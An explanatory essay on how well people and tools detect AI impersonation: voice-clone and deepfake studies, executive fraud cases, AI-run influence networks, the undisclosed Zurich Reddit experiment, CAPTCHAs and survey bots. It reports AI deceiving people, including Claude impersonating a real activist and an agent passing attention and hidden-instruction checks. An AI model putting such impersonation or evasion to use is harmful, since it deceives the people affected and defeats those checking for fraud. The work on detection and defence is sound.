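Fraudsters now use cloned voices, and sometimes faked video, to make urgent calls to executives while posing as their boss. The executive may have only minutes to decide and has no other calls to compare it with, whereas an editor with 400 applications can search them for repeated phone numbers. Most people can barely tell the best clones from real speech, so those who see through a fraud tend to notice what the impostor wants or doesn't know.

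### Cloned voices

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, 2024) cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, using two recordings of each speaker. They had 300 people listen to single clips, mostly a few seconds long, and say whether each voice was real or AI. The listeners caught 61% of the clones and wrongly flagged 33% of the real voices, a d' of about 0.73. They did slightly better on longer clips.

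In a second test, closer to targeted impersonation, another 304 people heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some of the voices were AI. The median listener answered "same" for 100% of pairs from one real person, 11% of pairs from two people with similar voices, and 83% of pairs that matched a real clip with a clone of the same speaker. The median rate of "same" answers was therefore about nine times as high for the real person as for a human soundalike, but only about 1.2 times as high as for a clone.

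Listeners were even worse at detecting clones in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). One group of 50 had a d' of 0.10, which is indistinguishable from guessing, and a second group of 50 scored 0.13. Listeners were much better at detecting generic AI voices that didn't copy anyone (1.30). However, the researchers had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from all the recordings, which may have taken away clues that listeners could have used.

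Listeners also doubted real people more when the AI voices were good clones. They labelled 38% of the human recordings as AI, compared with 19% of the same recordings when the AI voices were generic. A bank that warns its staff about excellent clones could see a similar rise in false positives.

*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices* reused these clips to test 172 people, who had a d' of 0.20 for voices and 0.85 for faces. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* also found that people's scores on one task explained only about 2% of the variation in their scores on the other. An employee who is good at spotting fake photographs may therefore be poor at detecting fake voices on the telephone. Listeners who said they paid attention to breathing were slightly more accurate, but this may be due to chance, because breathing was one of eight cues tested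 and breaths had supposedly been removed from the recordings.

People did better in three older studies that Barrington and colleagues cite, with 70–80% accuracy against less advanced clones. Nautilus reports that in one of these, fake speech fooled listeners about 27% of the time, and neither hearing examples first nor replaying the clips helped much. A 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues covered 56 papers and found average accuracy of about 62% for audio, 57% for video and 53% for images, but many of the fakes in those papers are now several generations old.

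### Faces and video

*Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* tested 63 super-recognizers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise real faces, on single photographs, half of them generated with StyleGAN3. Their discrimination score (d') was 0.02, where zero is chance. Two groups of ordinary people scored −0.49 and −0.47, which means that they judged AI faces to be real more often than they did real faces.

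Other participants first had about five minutes of training. They saw typical flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, and then judged ten practice faces with feedback. Trained super-recognizers had a d' of 0.74, compared with −0.07 for trained ordinary people. The trained super-recognizers caught 64% of the AI faces, and their d' implies that they also flagged about 35% of the real ones. If one applicant in 100 used an AI photograph, only about 2% of the photographs they flagged would be AI-generated.

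Teaching people to look for flaws may also be the wrong approach. ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) points out that fraudsters can avoid pictures with visible errors. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, instead trained people to use their overall impression of a face. Dawel's earlier work with James Dunn suggests why this could work. Advanced AI faces tend to be unusually average, meaning symmetrical and well proportioned, according to UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026). The 36 super-recognizers in that study had only a modest advantage over the other 89 participants.

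Knowing the person doesn't help much either. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, had ChatGPT create new pictures of celebrities. People who knew a celebrity's face very well accepted 79% of the real photographs, compared with 59% for people who hardly knew the face. But they also accepted slightly more of the fakes (71% against 66%). Familiarity mostly made people less likely to mistake a real photograph for a fake. Showing people two genuine photographs beside the picture helped more, raising their sensitivity (d') from 0.10 to 0.46.

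| What people judged | AI cases labelled AI | Real cases labelled AI | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice clones, Barrington and colleagues | 61% | 33% | 0.73 |
| Voice clones, Lavan and colleagues, first test | 42% | 38% | 0.10 |
| Voice clones, *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* | 51% | 44% | 0.20 |
| Invented faces, same study | 57% | 26% | 0.85 |
| Invented faces, Kramer and colleagues | 20% | 38% | −0.50 |
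| Celebrities, same study | 32% | 30% | 0.10 |
| Celebrities beside two real photographs | 56% | 38% | 0.46 |

Most of these d' values are averages over individual judges, so they can differ slightly from what the two rates would give.

Video offers more evidence, and people usually do better with it. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), participants watched clips and judged whether the speaker was the person named. They rejected about 12% of the genuine clips and accepted more than 25% of the fakes, which gives a d' of just under 1.9 at best. They accepted 8% to 32% of the fakes, depending on the type of video. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people judged clips that AI had altered in whole or part. They were 75% accurate, better than every automated detector tested, but some alterations were obvious changes of visual style. Köbis's participants, by contrast, had a d' of 0.48.

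All these judges watched recordings and knew to look for fakes, or at least for a mismatch. Someone on a live call can ask questions, but seldom has any warning that the caller may be fake.

### Four attacks on people at work

In January 2024 a finance worker at the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, got a message about a secret transaction, claiming to be from the company's chief financial officer. Hong Kong police said the worker suspected phishing at first. The worker then joined a video call in which, according to Fortune (2024), the chief financial officer and other staff were deepfakes. They looked and sounded like colleagues, so the worker dismissed the suspicion and sent about $25 million. Police said the deepfakes mostly gave orders and hardly interacted with the victim. The worker discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

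Six months later, an executive at Ferrari received WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Bloomberg reported that the number was unfamiliar but the voice on the call that followed had Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller said the number was new because the deal was secret. The executive noticed a slightly mechanical intonation and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days before, and the caller hung up.

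The executive's question gave much stronger evidence than the voice did. Barrington's listeners were about 1.9 times as likely to flag a cloned voice as a real one. Suppose the real Vigna would fail to name the book one time in 20, and an impostor would nearly always fail. A failure would then be almost 20 times as likely from an impostor, however good the clone.

In May 2025 the FBI warned that people were impersonating senior American officials with text messages and AI-generated voice messages. The senders tried to build a relationship with their targets and then get into their accounts, often by proposing a move to another messaging service. That month The Wall Street Journal reported that someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had contacted senators, governors and business leaders, some of whom heard a voice like hers. Some recipients became suspicious when the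 impersonator asked questions about President Trump that Wiles should have been able to answer.

The largest of the four cases took place in Italy in February 2026. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) cites two unnamed sources who said that fraudsters stole €95 million from Fideuram, the private bank of the Intesa Sanpaolo group. Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, got a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the group's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a transaction abroad. Then a caller using the cloned voice of a senior lawyer confirmed the request. The French report *Des escrocs ont utilisé un deepfake vocal généré par IA* adds that 11 forged documents supported the request. Molesini told the finance department to arrange the transfers, mainly to China and Hong Kong.

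The bank noticed irregularities in the transfers, but nothing about the message or the voice seems to have given the fraud away. The bank alerted other banks and the authorities, who recovered about €53 million. Reuters puts the sum still missing at about €36 million, which leaves some €6 million unaccounted for. Fideuram and Intesa declined to comment, and the sources said that no Fideuram executive was under investigation.

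### Authority, urgency and secrecy

A fraudster who can't improve the clone can still make the victim less willing to call it fake. Suppose an order from the boss makes Barrington's listeners demand more evidence before they say "AI", shifting their criterion by one standard deviation. They would then catch 23% of the clones instead of 61%, even though their ability to tell clones from real voices hadn't changed. They would also flag only 7% of the real voices, so the change might feel like an improvement on the many days without an attack.

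Authority works partly by making it worse to question a genuine request. In the earlier payment example, a $50 telephone check was worth making even on an ordinary request. But an employee who has to ask the supposed boss to prove who is calling may fear the reaction. If that embarrassment feels as bad as losing $5,000, the ratio needed to justify a check rises from 1 to 100. In the basic bell-curve model, a listener with a d' of 0.73 would almost never hear evidence that strong. The company can reduce the embarrassment by making checks routine, so that asking for proof doesn't imply an accusation.

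Fraudsters also impersonate people other than an employee's boss. Reuters describes how they used the cloned voice of an Italian minister in 2025 to persuade the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad. He later got the money back.

Urgency leaves the victim no time to check, and secrecy gives them a reason not to ask a colleague. Secrecy can also explain away warning signs, so that an unfamiliar number seems much less suspicious once the victim believes that a confidential deal requires a separate phone. But secrecy can also alert the victim. The mention of a secret transaction first made the Arup worker suspicious.

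Apparent confirmation by several people overcame that suspicion, and the lawyer's call served the same purpose at Fideuram. Suppose a fraudster's imitation is convincing half the time, while a genuine caller always sounds convincing. One convincing contact then doubles the odds that a request is genuine, and three independent contacts would raise them eightfold. If the same fraudster produced all three with the same software, the second and third add almost nothing. This is the same problem as with correlated judges, but here the fraudster chooses the correlation and hides it.

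### Human, AI or both

TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message* says that no humans were behind the lawyer's call to Molesini. Reuters reports only that the callers used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. A person may have spoken through voice-changing software or typed lines for software to read out, or a language model may have held the conversation alone. Molesini only needed to know whether the lawyer had called, and any impostor, human or AI, would have failed a question like the one asked at Ferrari.

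Correctly identifying a voice as AI can still lead a bank to the wrong decision. Lavan and colleagues note that people who have lost their speech sometimes use a clone of their own voice. A bank that refused every synthetic voice would lock them out of their accounts.

A journalist can also mistake one real person for another. Gizmodo reports that in October 2025 a reporter for the London *Times* wanted a comment from Bill de Blasio, the former mayor of New York, but emailed a different man whose real name was Bill DeBlasio. He used ChatGPT to write his answer about the policies of Zohran Mamdani, who was then running for mayor, and the newspaper published the remarks as the former mayor's. A test for AI text might have prompted a second look, but so might checking whose email address it was.

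### Applicants and experts

Interviewers have more time than the victim of an urgent call, and they can ask whatever they like. The FBI warned of deepfake job applicants as early as 2022, according to CNews' *Дипфейк проходит собеседование* (2026). The FBI's notice described interviews in which the lips didn't match the speech or a cough could be heard but not seen. These cues were useful then, but they depend on flaws that developers want to remove anyway.

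In 2024, KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to resist fraud, hired a North Korean worker for a software job after four video interviews. He had taken a real American's identity and applied with a stock photograph altered with AI. In each interview, KnowBe4 confirmed that his face matched the photograph. The company discovered the fraud when its security software detected malware loading on his new laptop. The interviewers were right that he was human, but matching his face to a photograph he had supplied could not prove who he was.

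Interviewers who suspect an AI sometimes ask questions that a machine should handle badly. Expert networks arrange paid calls between investors and people with industry experience, and investors currently want anyone who knows about AI. *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors* (Hoffman, *Semafor*, October 2026) reports that these networks are adding screening and identity checks, with questions meant to trip up AI avatars.

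Such questions might work on an avatar that a language model runs by itself. In the American Turing tests, interrogators who tried to override the model's instructions were among the most accurate. But a human impostor who reads a chatbot's answers off a second screen can ignore an instruction aimed at the machine, and will have a fluent reply to most technical questions. An interviewer could instead ask about the candidate's past, such as who opposed a certain decision in a previous job. The Ferrari executive already knew the answer to his question, but an interviewer who has never met the candidate usually doesn't, and would have to check the answer with a former colleague.

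Journalists face the same difficulty with sources. In April 2025 the trade publication Press Gazette revealed that Barbara Santini, one of Britain's most quoted psychologists, does not exist. *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts* (Waugh, 2025) explains that a public relations agent for businesses including a sex-toy website had answered reporters' requests in her name. The reporters were deceived by a source who could email a quotation before the deadline.

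Dan Simon runs Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts. He told Press Gazette that he sees real agencies representing invented experts, and real people with invented expertise. Checking whether the person exists would catch only the invented experts. Qwoted runs submissions through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and it banned one widely quoted finance expert for repeatedly submitting AI-generated text and for failing its verification.

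In *The age of impersonators and AI*, Looi (2026) reports hearing at a conference that, after an impostor posed as Caroline Williams, *Science* had begun to insist on a video call with every journalist. This should stop an impostor who can only write emails. It may work less well against the kind of software used to fake Arup's finance chief, although an editor who asks about the story would test the fake harder than the Arup worker did. A stranger showing their own face would also pass unless the editor knew what Williams looked like.

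### Official loss figures

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses for 2024. About $2.8 billion of this came from 21,442 complaints of business email compromise, in which fraudsters typically pose as an executive or a supplier to get a payment. The Federal Trade Commission, which gathers reports from consumers, put losses to impostors of all kinds at $2.95 billion in the same year. Adding the two agencies' figures would count some victims twice.

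These categories describe the story the fraudster told, not whether they used AI, so most of the money may have gone to people who used none. Victims often can't tell whether a voice was cloned. Many never report their losses, particularly companies that fear for their reputations. Failed attempts, like the one at Ferrari, add nothing to the total. The figures can also include money that banks later recover.

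A few very large thefts can also distort the figures. The average loss per complaint of business email compromise was about $129,000. The Fideuram theft, at about $108 million, was more than 800 times as large, and it alone would have added 4% to the American total for the category.

A company also cannot use these totals as a base rate, because nobody counts the genuine requests executives made in the same year.

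## Finding AI accounts in influence operations

An influence operation is an attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. An analyst investigating one can spend weeks comparing hundreds of accounts, whereas a bank employee may have only minutes to judge one caller. Besides reading what each account posts, the analyst can check when it was created, when it posts and which other accounts it promotes.

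Analysts seldom learn whether they were right about a fake account, because the people behind it rarely admit it. A faked payment request, by contrast, usually comes to light when the real executive denies making it. In October 2026 Graphika, a New York firm that tracks online networks, linked several X accounts to Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China campaign. One had more than 200,000 followers and presented itself as a blog on Philippine culture. According to ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026), Graphika could not tell whether the account's original operator had sold it, lost it to a hijacker or lost control of it some other way.

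As in the Caroline Williams case, detecting AI text isn't enough to tell whether an account is genuine. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which mostly covers the first half of the year, found generative AI in every influence network it describes, but many honest users also write with AI.

### Scoring accounts one at a time

Researchers first tried to automate the task with software that rated each account separately. The best-known tool, Botometer, scored Twitter accounts by how closely they resembled known bots (accounts run by software). Many academics used it to estimate how many bots were taking part in a debate.

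Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts in two languages, taken from three sets of verified bots and two sets of verified humans. They followed the accounts' scores over time and concluded that most studies using the tool would unknowingly count many humans as bots and many bots as humans.

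When bots are rare, even a modest false-positive rate can mean that most flagged accounts belong to people, which inflates estimates of the number of bots. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* goes further and concludes that research based on Botometer had "just investigated false positives and artifacts".

Good results on test data made bot detectors look better than they were. Zachary Schutzman, a researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that his team trained a very simple model on a public bot dataset and got about 99% accuracy, as good as other researchers' complicated neural networks. The dataset was probably too easy. If all the bots in a dataset come from one spam campaign, for example, a model can score well by recognising that campaign and still fail on the next one.

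"Bot" was also the wrong category for finding deception, because it includes an account that automatically posts weather warnings and misleads nobody, but excludes a person paid to post propaganda under ten false names.

Botometer stopped scoring new activity in 2023, after Twitter ended free access to its data. By then the large platforms had turned to looking for deceptive networks. Meta removes what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts work together under false identities to mislead people. It says it bases removals on how the accounts behave, not the opinions they post.

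### What connects the accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of about 70 false news sites that covered several continents and appeared unrelated. The sites shared a single hosting deployment, and their web addresses were all registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. More than 250 X accounts, most of them created that June and July, commented on the articles. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. Anthropic traced the sites to a French advertising agency, which had used Anthropic's model Claude to write and rewrite the stories.

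A shared deployment, matching dates or matching articles could each have an innocent explanation. Honest local newspapers that use the same news agency also publish near-identical articles within minutes of each other, and thousands of unrelated small sites share a hosting company. All three together are much harder to explain innocently.

Different investigators see different parts of an operation. An AI company can read the operator's instructions, often before anything appears in public, but Anthropic says it can't see what happens once the content is live. Meta can see logins, devices and payments on its own platforms. For example, one Russian network aimed mainly at France bought its advertisements mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. An outside firm such as Graphika has to work mainly from what the accounts show publicly.

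Language mistakes can still help identify an operation, even when AI didn't make them. That Russian network promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed academic body in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) notes that an article on the institute's website called Germany's traffic-light coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for "traffic light". The operators had told ChatGPT to hide signs that they were Russian in their social media posts, but the article didn't come from ChatGPT and was probably a machine translation.

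### A network and a genuine campaign

Suppose five accounts quote the same obscure post about a planned power line, and an analyst finds that all five were created in the same three months. If 10% of genuine accounts were created in that period, one account's creation date is almost no evidence of an operation. But if the five accounts belong to strangers, the chance that the other four were created in the same period as the first is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If half of all operations create their accounts in a single batch, the match is 5,000 times as likely from an operation as from five strangers.

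When a judge reads many messages from one writer, correlation between them makes each new message less informative. But correlation between different accounts is evidence of an influence operation, because strangers' accounts shouldn't be correlated.

The analyst has so far considered only operations and strangers, but the five accounts might belong to a real campaign, such as a residents' group that formed that spring and brought all five people to the site. Suppose that among every 1,000 groups of accounts that quote the same post, one is an operation, 50 are real campaigns and 949 are strangers. In the last column, the five accounts also share a device, which happens in 20% of operations but only one in 2,000 real campaigns. All these numbers are invented.

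| Explanation | Share of groups | Chance that all five dates match | Probability given the dates | Probability given the dates and a shared device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0.1% | 50% | 2.4% | 91% |
| A real campaign | 5% | 40% | 97.1% | 9% |
| Five strangers | 94.9% | 0.01% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |

The dates are almost certainly not a coincidence, but the chance of an operation is still only 2.4%. An analyst who failed to consider real campaigns as another explanation would have put that chance at 84%.

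Shared topics, hashtags and slogans have the same weakness as the dates. Activists also copy one another's wording and post when an organiser asks them to, so these cues are much better for telling a group from unrelated accounts than for telling a fake group from a real one. Shared devices and payment details are more useful, but usually only the platform can see them.

The American argument over data centres shows how easily people can confuse foreign influence operations with genuine opposition. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose operators posed as Americans and posted comments blaming data centres for rising electricity bills, alongside links to genuine news stories. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed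 data centres in their communities. Ben Nimmo, who leads threat investigations at OpenAI, said the debate existed before the operation and there was no sign the operation had succeeded. OpenAI depends on data centres and would gain if people dismissed the opposition as foreign, so its finding that the campaign had little effect is fairly credible.

In Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), the founder of a pro-AI group says foreign accounts are driving opposition to U.S. data centers, while Greenpeace's research director replies that companies point to "outside agitators" to dodge legitimate criticism. Investigators who find a few false accounts in a large movement can infer very little about its other members.

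OpenAI had better evidence in a second case, which involved accounts that attacked American technology policy and falsely claimed that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data. Accounts from both campaigns quoted the same post within a few hours. OpenAI then checked every account that had quoted it, and all of them looked fake. They were created in late 2025 and had few posts and few or no followers. X appears to have suspended them all independently. Analysts seldom get this kind of outside check, although X may have relied on the same signs.

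### How companies found real operations

The companies rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. A rating of one means the content stays within a single community on one platform. The table shows how five operations were discovered.

| Operation | First lead | What tied it together | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| False news sites run by a French agency (Anthropic) | An existing investigation in the region | Registration dates, hosting, near-identical articles | 2 |
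| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner | The operator's links to Russian state bodies | 4 |
| Posts praising a Kenyan minister (Anthropic) | A tip from OpenAI | One template, in batches of exactly 50 posts | 1 |
| About 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters (Anthropic) | Anthropic's own detection systems | One dashboard that controlled the accounts | 2 |
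| International Burke Institute (OpenAI) | AI-written social media posts | Accounts that promoted the same website | 3 |

Two of these investigations began with tips from outsiders, and Meta found its part of the Burke network after OpenAI shared information. The operation with the widest reach barely needed false accounts because its content aired on FM radio.

Some of the material was also human work, so a test for AI would have correctly passed it. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the Burke Institute's website and found that 34 were copied from other people, sometimes with the wrong author's name attached. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the institute has disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings. In another case, Russian operatives recruited real people in Latin America to do research for a fake institute. Antoniuk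 (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes OpenAI's view that these people worked in good faith and did not know who was behind it. Someone who interviewed one of them would therefore have found a real person who was not trying to deceive anyone.

Threat reports list only operations that somebody found, so they can't be used to calculate what share of operations are detected. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Meta concludes that behavioural detection still works against AI-enabled networks, but it bases this on networks it detected, and its report would omit any that behaved too normally to attract attention.

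If two companies searched independently, the overlap between their lists would suggest how many operations both had missed. Suppose one found 20 operations, the other found 15, and 5 were on both lists. The second company found a quarter of the first one's operations. If it also found a quarter of all operations, the total would be about 60. The two companies found 30 between them, so they would have missed about 30. In practice the companies pass each other leads, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

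### An undisclosed test on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* says the researchers used dozens of accounts and reviewed the AI's comments before posting them. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the AI wrote more than a thousand comments and posed as various people, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. BGR adds that the AI tailored its arguments to users' Reddit histories.

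The forum's members go there to critique arguments, and its moderators enforce detailed rules, including a ban on undisclosed AI. But the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them after it had ended. A thousand comments over four months is about eight a day on a very popular forum, so a typical reader would have seen few of them and had little reason to connect them. The invented identities also made it harder to voice suspicion, since anyone who questioned the assault survivor's story risked accusing a real survivor of lying.

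The experiment measured persuasion, not detection, so it doesn't show how often readers spotted the AI accounts. Some readers may have had doubts and kept quiet, and Reddit, which can see logins, may have caught accounts that the moderators missed. The researchers, who reviewed the comments, could also have removed odd ones that would have exposed a fully automatic system.

The moderators objected that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the moderators also disputed the need for the study, since OpenAI had tested models on data from the same forum without involving unwitting users. A spokeswoman told Ho (2025) of *The Washington Post* that a university ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated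 posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but warned the lead researcher. The university later promised to review its procedures, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

The best defence of such secrecy is that a warning would change how people behave. In the Personal Imitation Game, few of the friends suspected an AI when nobody had told them to expect one. But moderators could agree in advance to unannounced tests, much as companies send their own staff fake phishing emails. Not every user would have consented, but the testers could still avoid impersonating victims of abuse.

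### Swarms of varied accounts

Older bot networks posted copies of the same message, and much network detection relies on that repetition. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) warns that this may stop working. AI agents can each keep up a separate character, write in their own style and respond to people, while still working towards one operator's goal. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, compare the old networks to a megaphone and a swarm to a "coordinated social organism". They see a danger of false consensus, in which people change their views because everyone else seems to agree.

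In the example of the five accounts, an operator could create each account at a random time. Matching dates would then be as likely from strangers as from an operation, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 instead of 5,000.

Operators already try to make their accounts harder to detect. The Malaysian platform "warmed up" its accounts before use and regularly changed their internet addresses. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell once they were old enough to look established.

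The operation closest to a swarm supported the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Anthropic found that the operators did not share account infrastructure or visibly coordinate, but they used a common AI agent whose memory held lists of approved sources, banned words and ways to avoid detection. They also had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then chat with his contacts in his name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise it wasn't him. Anthropic could see the same playbook in each workspace, but a social media company would have seen only the resulting posts.

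However, Meta reported in August 2026 that it had not yet seen hostile groups use autonomous agents on a large scale. Many operators are also still clumsy. Darren Linvill, who studies Spamouflage at Clemson University, told the Associated Press that it is "famously bad at mimicking real Americans". Attempts to look normal can also leave patterns. One Russian network prepared some of its Facebook pages by posting legitimate news months before Hungary's election, then renamed its dormant pages simultaneously just before the campaign began.

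The accounts in a swarm have to push opinion in the same direction, so they can't hide everything they have in common. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want platforms to look for statistically unlikely agreement, according to the Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*. But it is hard to know how much agreement to expect. Ten randomly chosen people will all oppose a project about one time in 1,000 if opinion is evenly split, but about one time in 30 if 71% of people oppose it, as with data centres. People who comment online are also far from a random sample, and angry opponents may be the only ones who bother.

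An AI company may see a shared agent that a platform can't, but only while the operator uses that company's model. OpenAI says China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models, which operators can run on their own computers. When they do, no AI company sees the prompts, and platforms have to find the accounts from their behaviour alone.

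## Verification that does not depend on spotting the AI

An employee who calls the boss back on a known number can expose an impostor even if the voice sounded right. Checks like this keep working as imitations improve, unless the impostor gets hold of whatever the check relies on. But people often overestimate what a check proves.

### Three different questions

A check can establish that a human is present, that they are who they claim to be, or that they are acting freely. Websites try to establish the first with CAPTCHAs, puzzles that are supposed to be easy for people and hard for software. 爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026) notes that attackers can pass the puzzles to services that pay people to solve them. The website then correctly detects a human, who is the paid solver rather than the visitor.

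A call-back can confirm someone's identity and still let a fraud through. If Fideuram's finance department had called the chairman before sending the money, it would have reached the right man, and he would have confirmed the order because the fraudsters had deceived him.

Banks sometimes hold a large transfer for a day so that a customer under pressure from a scammer has time to reconsider. The delay doesn't show who asked for the transfer, and an AI can wait as long as it needs to.

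### Puzzles

Ordinary CAPTCHAs no longer separate people from software. 爱范儿 cites a 2023 study that compared people's results with those of bots in published attacks. On puzzle types with comparable data, bots were right 85–100% of the time and people 50–85%, so a wrong answer was better evidence of a human than a right one.

In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) designed 27 new types of puzzle, such as counting holes or following an object that is visible only when it moves. They kept only designs that people found easy and that Gemini 3 Flash, a fast Google model, usually failed. People solved 98.8% of the final puzzles, in 31 seconds on average. The best AI agent, running on GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%.

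Gemini 3 Flash solved 3.2% of the puzzles for a total of $6.50. If that total covers the full set of 519, each success cost about 40 cents. Liu and colleagues argue that attacks would be ruinously expensive, but they base this on GPT-5.2, whose attempts cost $3,122. Its scores suggest that it solved 8 puzzles out of 135, or one for every $390. An attacker would choose the cheaper model and keep trying, so a website that used these puzzles would also have to limit attempts, and it would still have no defence against people paid to solve them.

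Another approach is to check how the visitor reaches the answer. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%. Eight of the types were also tested in a version that required plausible clicks and drags. Opus's success rate on those eight fell from 88% to 24% in that version, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45%.

Newer models may do much better. Lausson (2026) reports in *« I'm Not a Robot »* that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of a browser game made of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs. But progress is uneven. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes a description of one of Anthropic's most powerful models trying to find the odd shape out and going over the same images for so long that the puzzle expired.

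Harder puzzles also shut out more people, especially those with disabilities, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They can block an AI assistant that a customer has asked to buy a ticket.

### AI agents that answer surveys

Researchers who run online surveys have long used attention checks, such as an instruction to choose "disagree", to catch careless participants. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks.

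The agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini with a prompt of about 500 words. It played a person of a given age, education and income, and remembered its earlier answers. Its software imitated reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. Westwood also tried "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for an AI and hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. The agent declined 97.7% of them. It gave itself away slightly by naming 75% of state capitals, more than most Americans could.

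Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 false responses could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential election. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents, so 52 extra supporters would cancel a lead of about three percentage points. But an attacker would also have to get the polling company to accept and select the agents.

Small models can also pass a survey's attention checks. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran three small open models 600 times on a test survey, using one ordinary graphics card for about three hours. Every run passed the attention checks on both question pages. The models got much of their help from the web page's code, which labels each question and its possible answers, so Panda and colleagues propose scrambling those labels.

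Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a survey platform undetected. Platforms such as Prolific track each participant's behaviour and devices over many surveys, and Westwood didn't test his agent against this tracking. He also withheld his code, so others can't repeat the experiment. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, and *PNAS*, which published Westwood's study, rejected the reply.

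Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, provide better evidence on both sides of this dispute. They tried 12 tests on 211 people who took a survey in person and on several AI agents. Five tests worked well:

- measuring the speed and rhythm of typing
- a reverse shibboleth in several parts
- two hidden instructions in transparent text, which software can read and people can't see
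- Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores a visitor's behaviour without showing a puzzle

Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five tests, while every commercial agent with simple instructions failed at least one. The table shows the results for seven platforms. The last two columns apply the earlier correction for false positives and misses. One assumes that the tests catch every AI, and the other assumes that they catch only two-thirds, the rate for the commercial agent that was hardest to detect. That agent had human help.

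| Platform | Failed at least one test | Estimated AI share if tests catch all | Estimated AI share if tests catch two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 6.0% | 4% | 6% |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 6% | 10% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 9% | 13% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 10% | 15% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 12% | 19% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% | 18% | 27% |
| Mechanical Turk | 41.0% | 40% | 60% |

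Prolific's failure rate did not differ significantly from that of the people tested in person. The estimates may also be too high, because people can more easily look up answers or paste text at home than with a researcher in the room.

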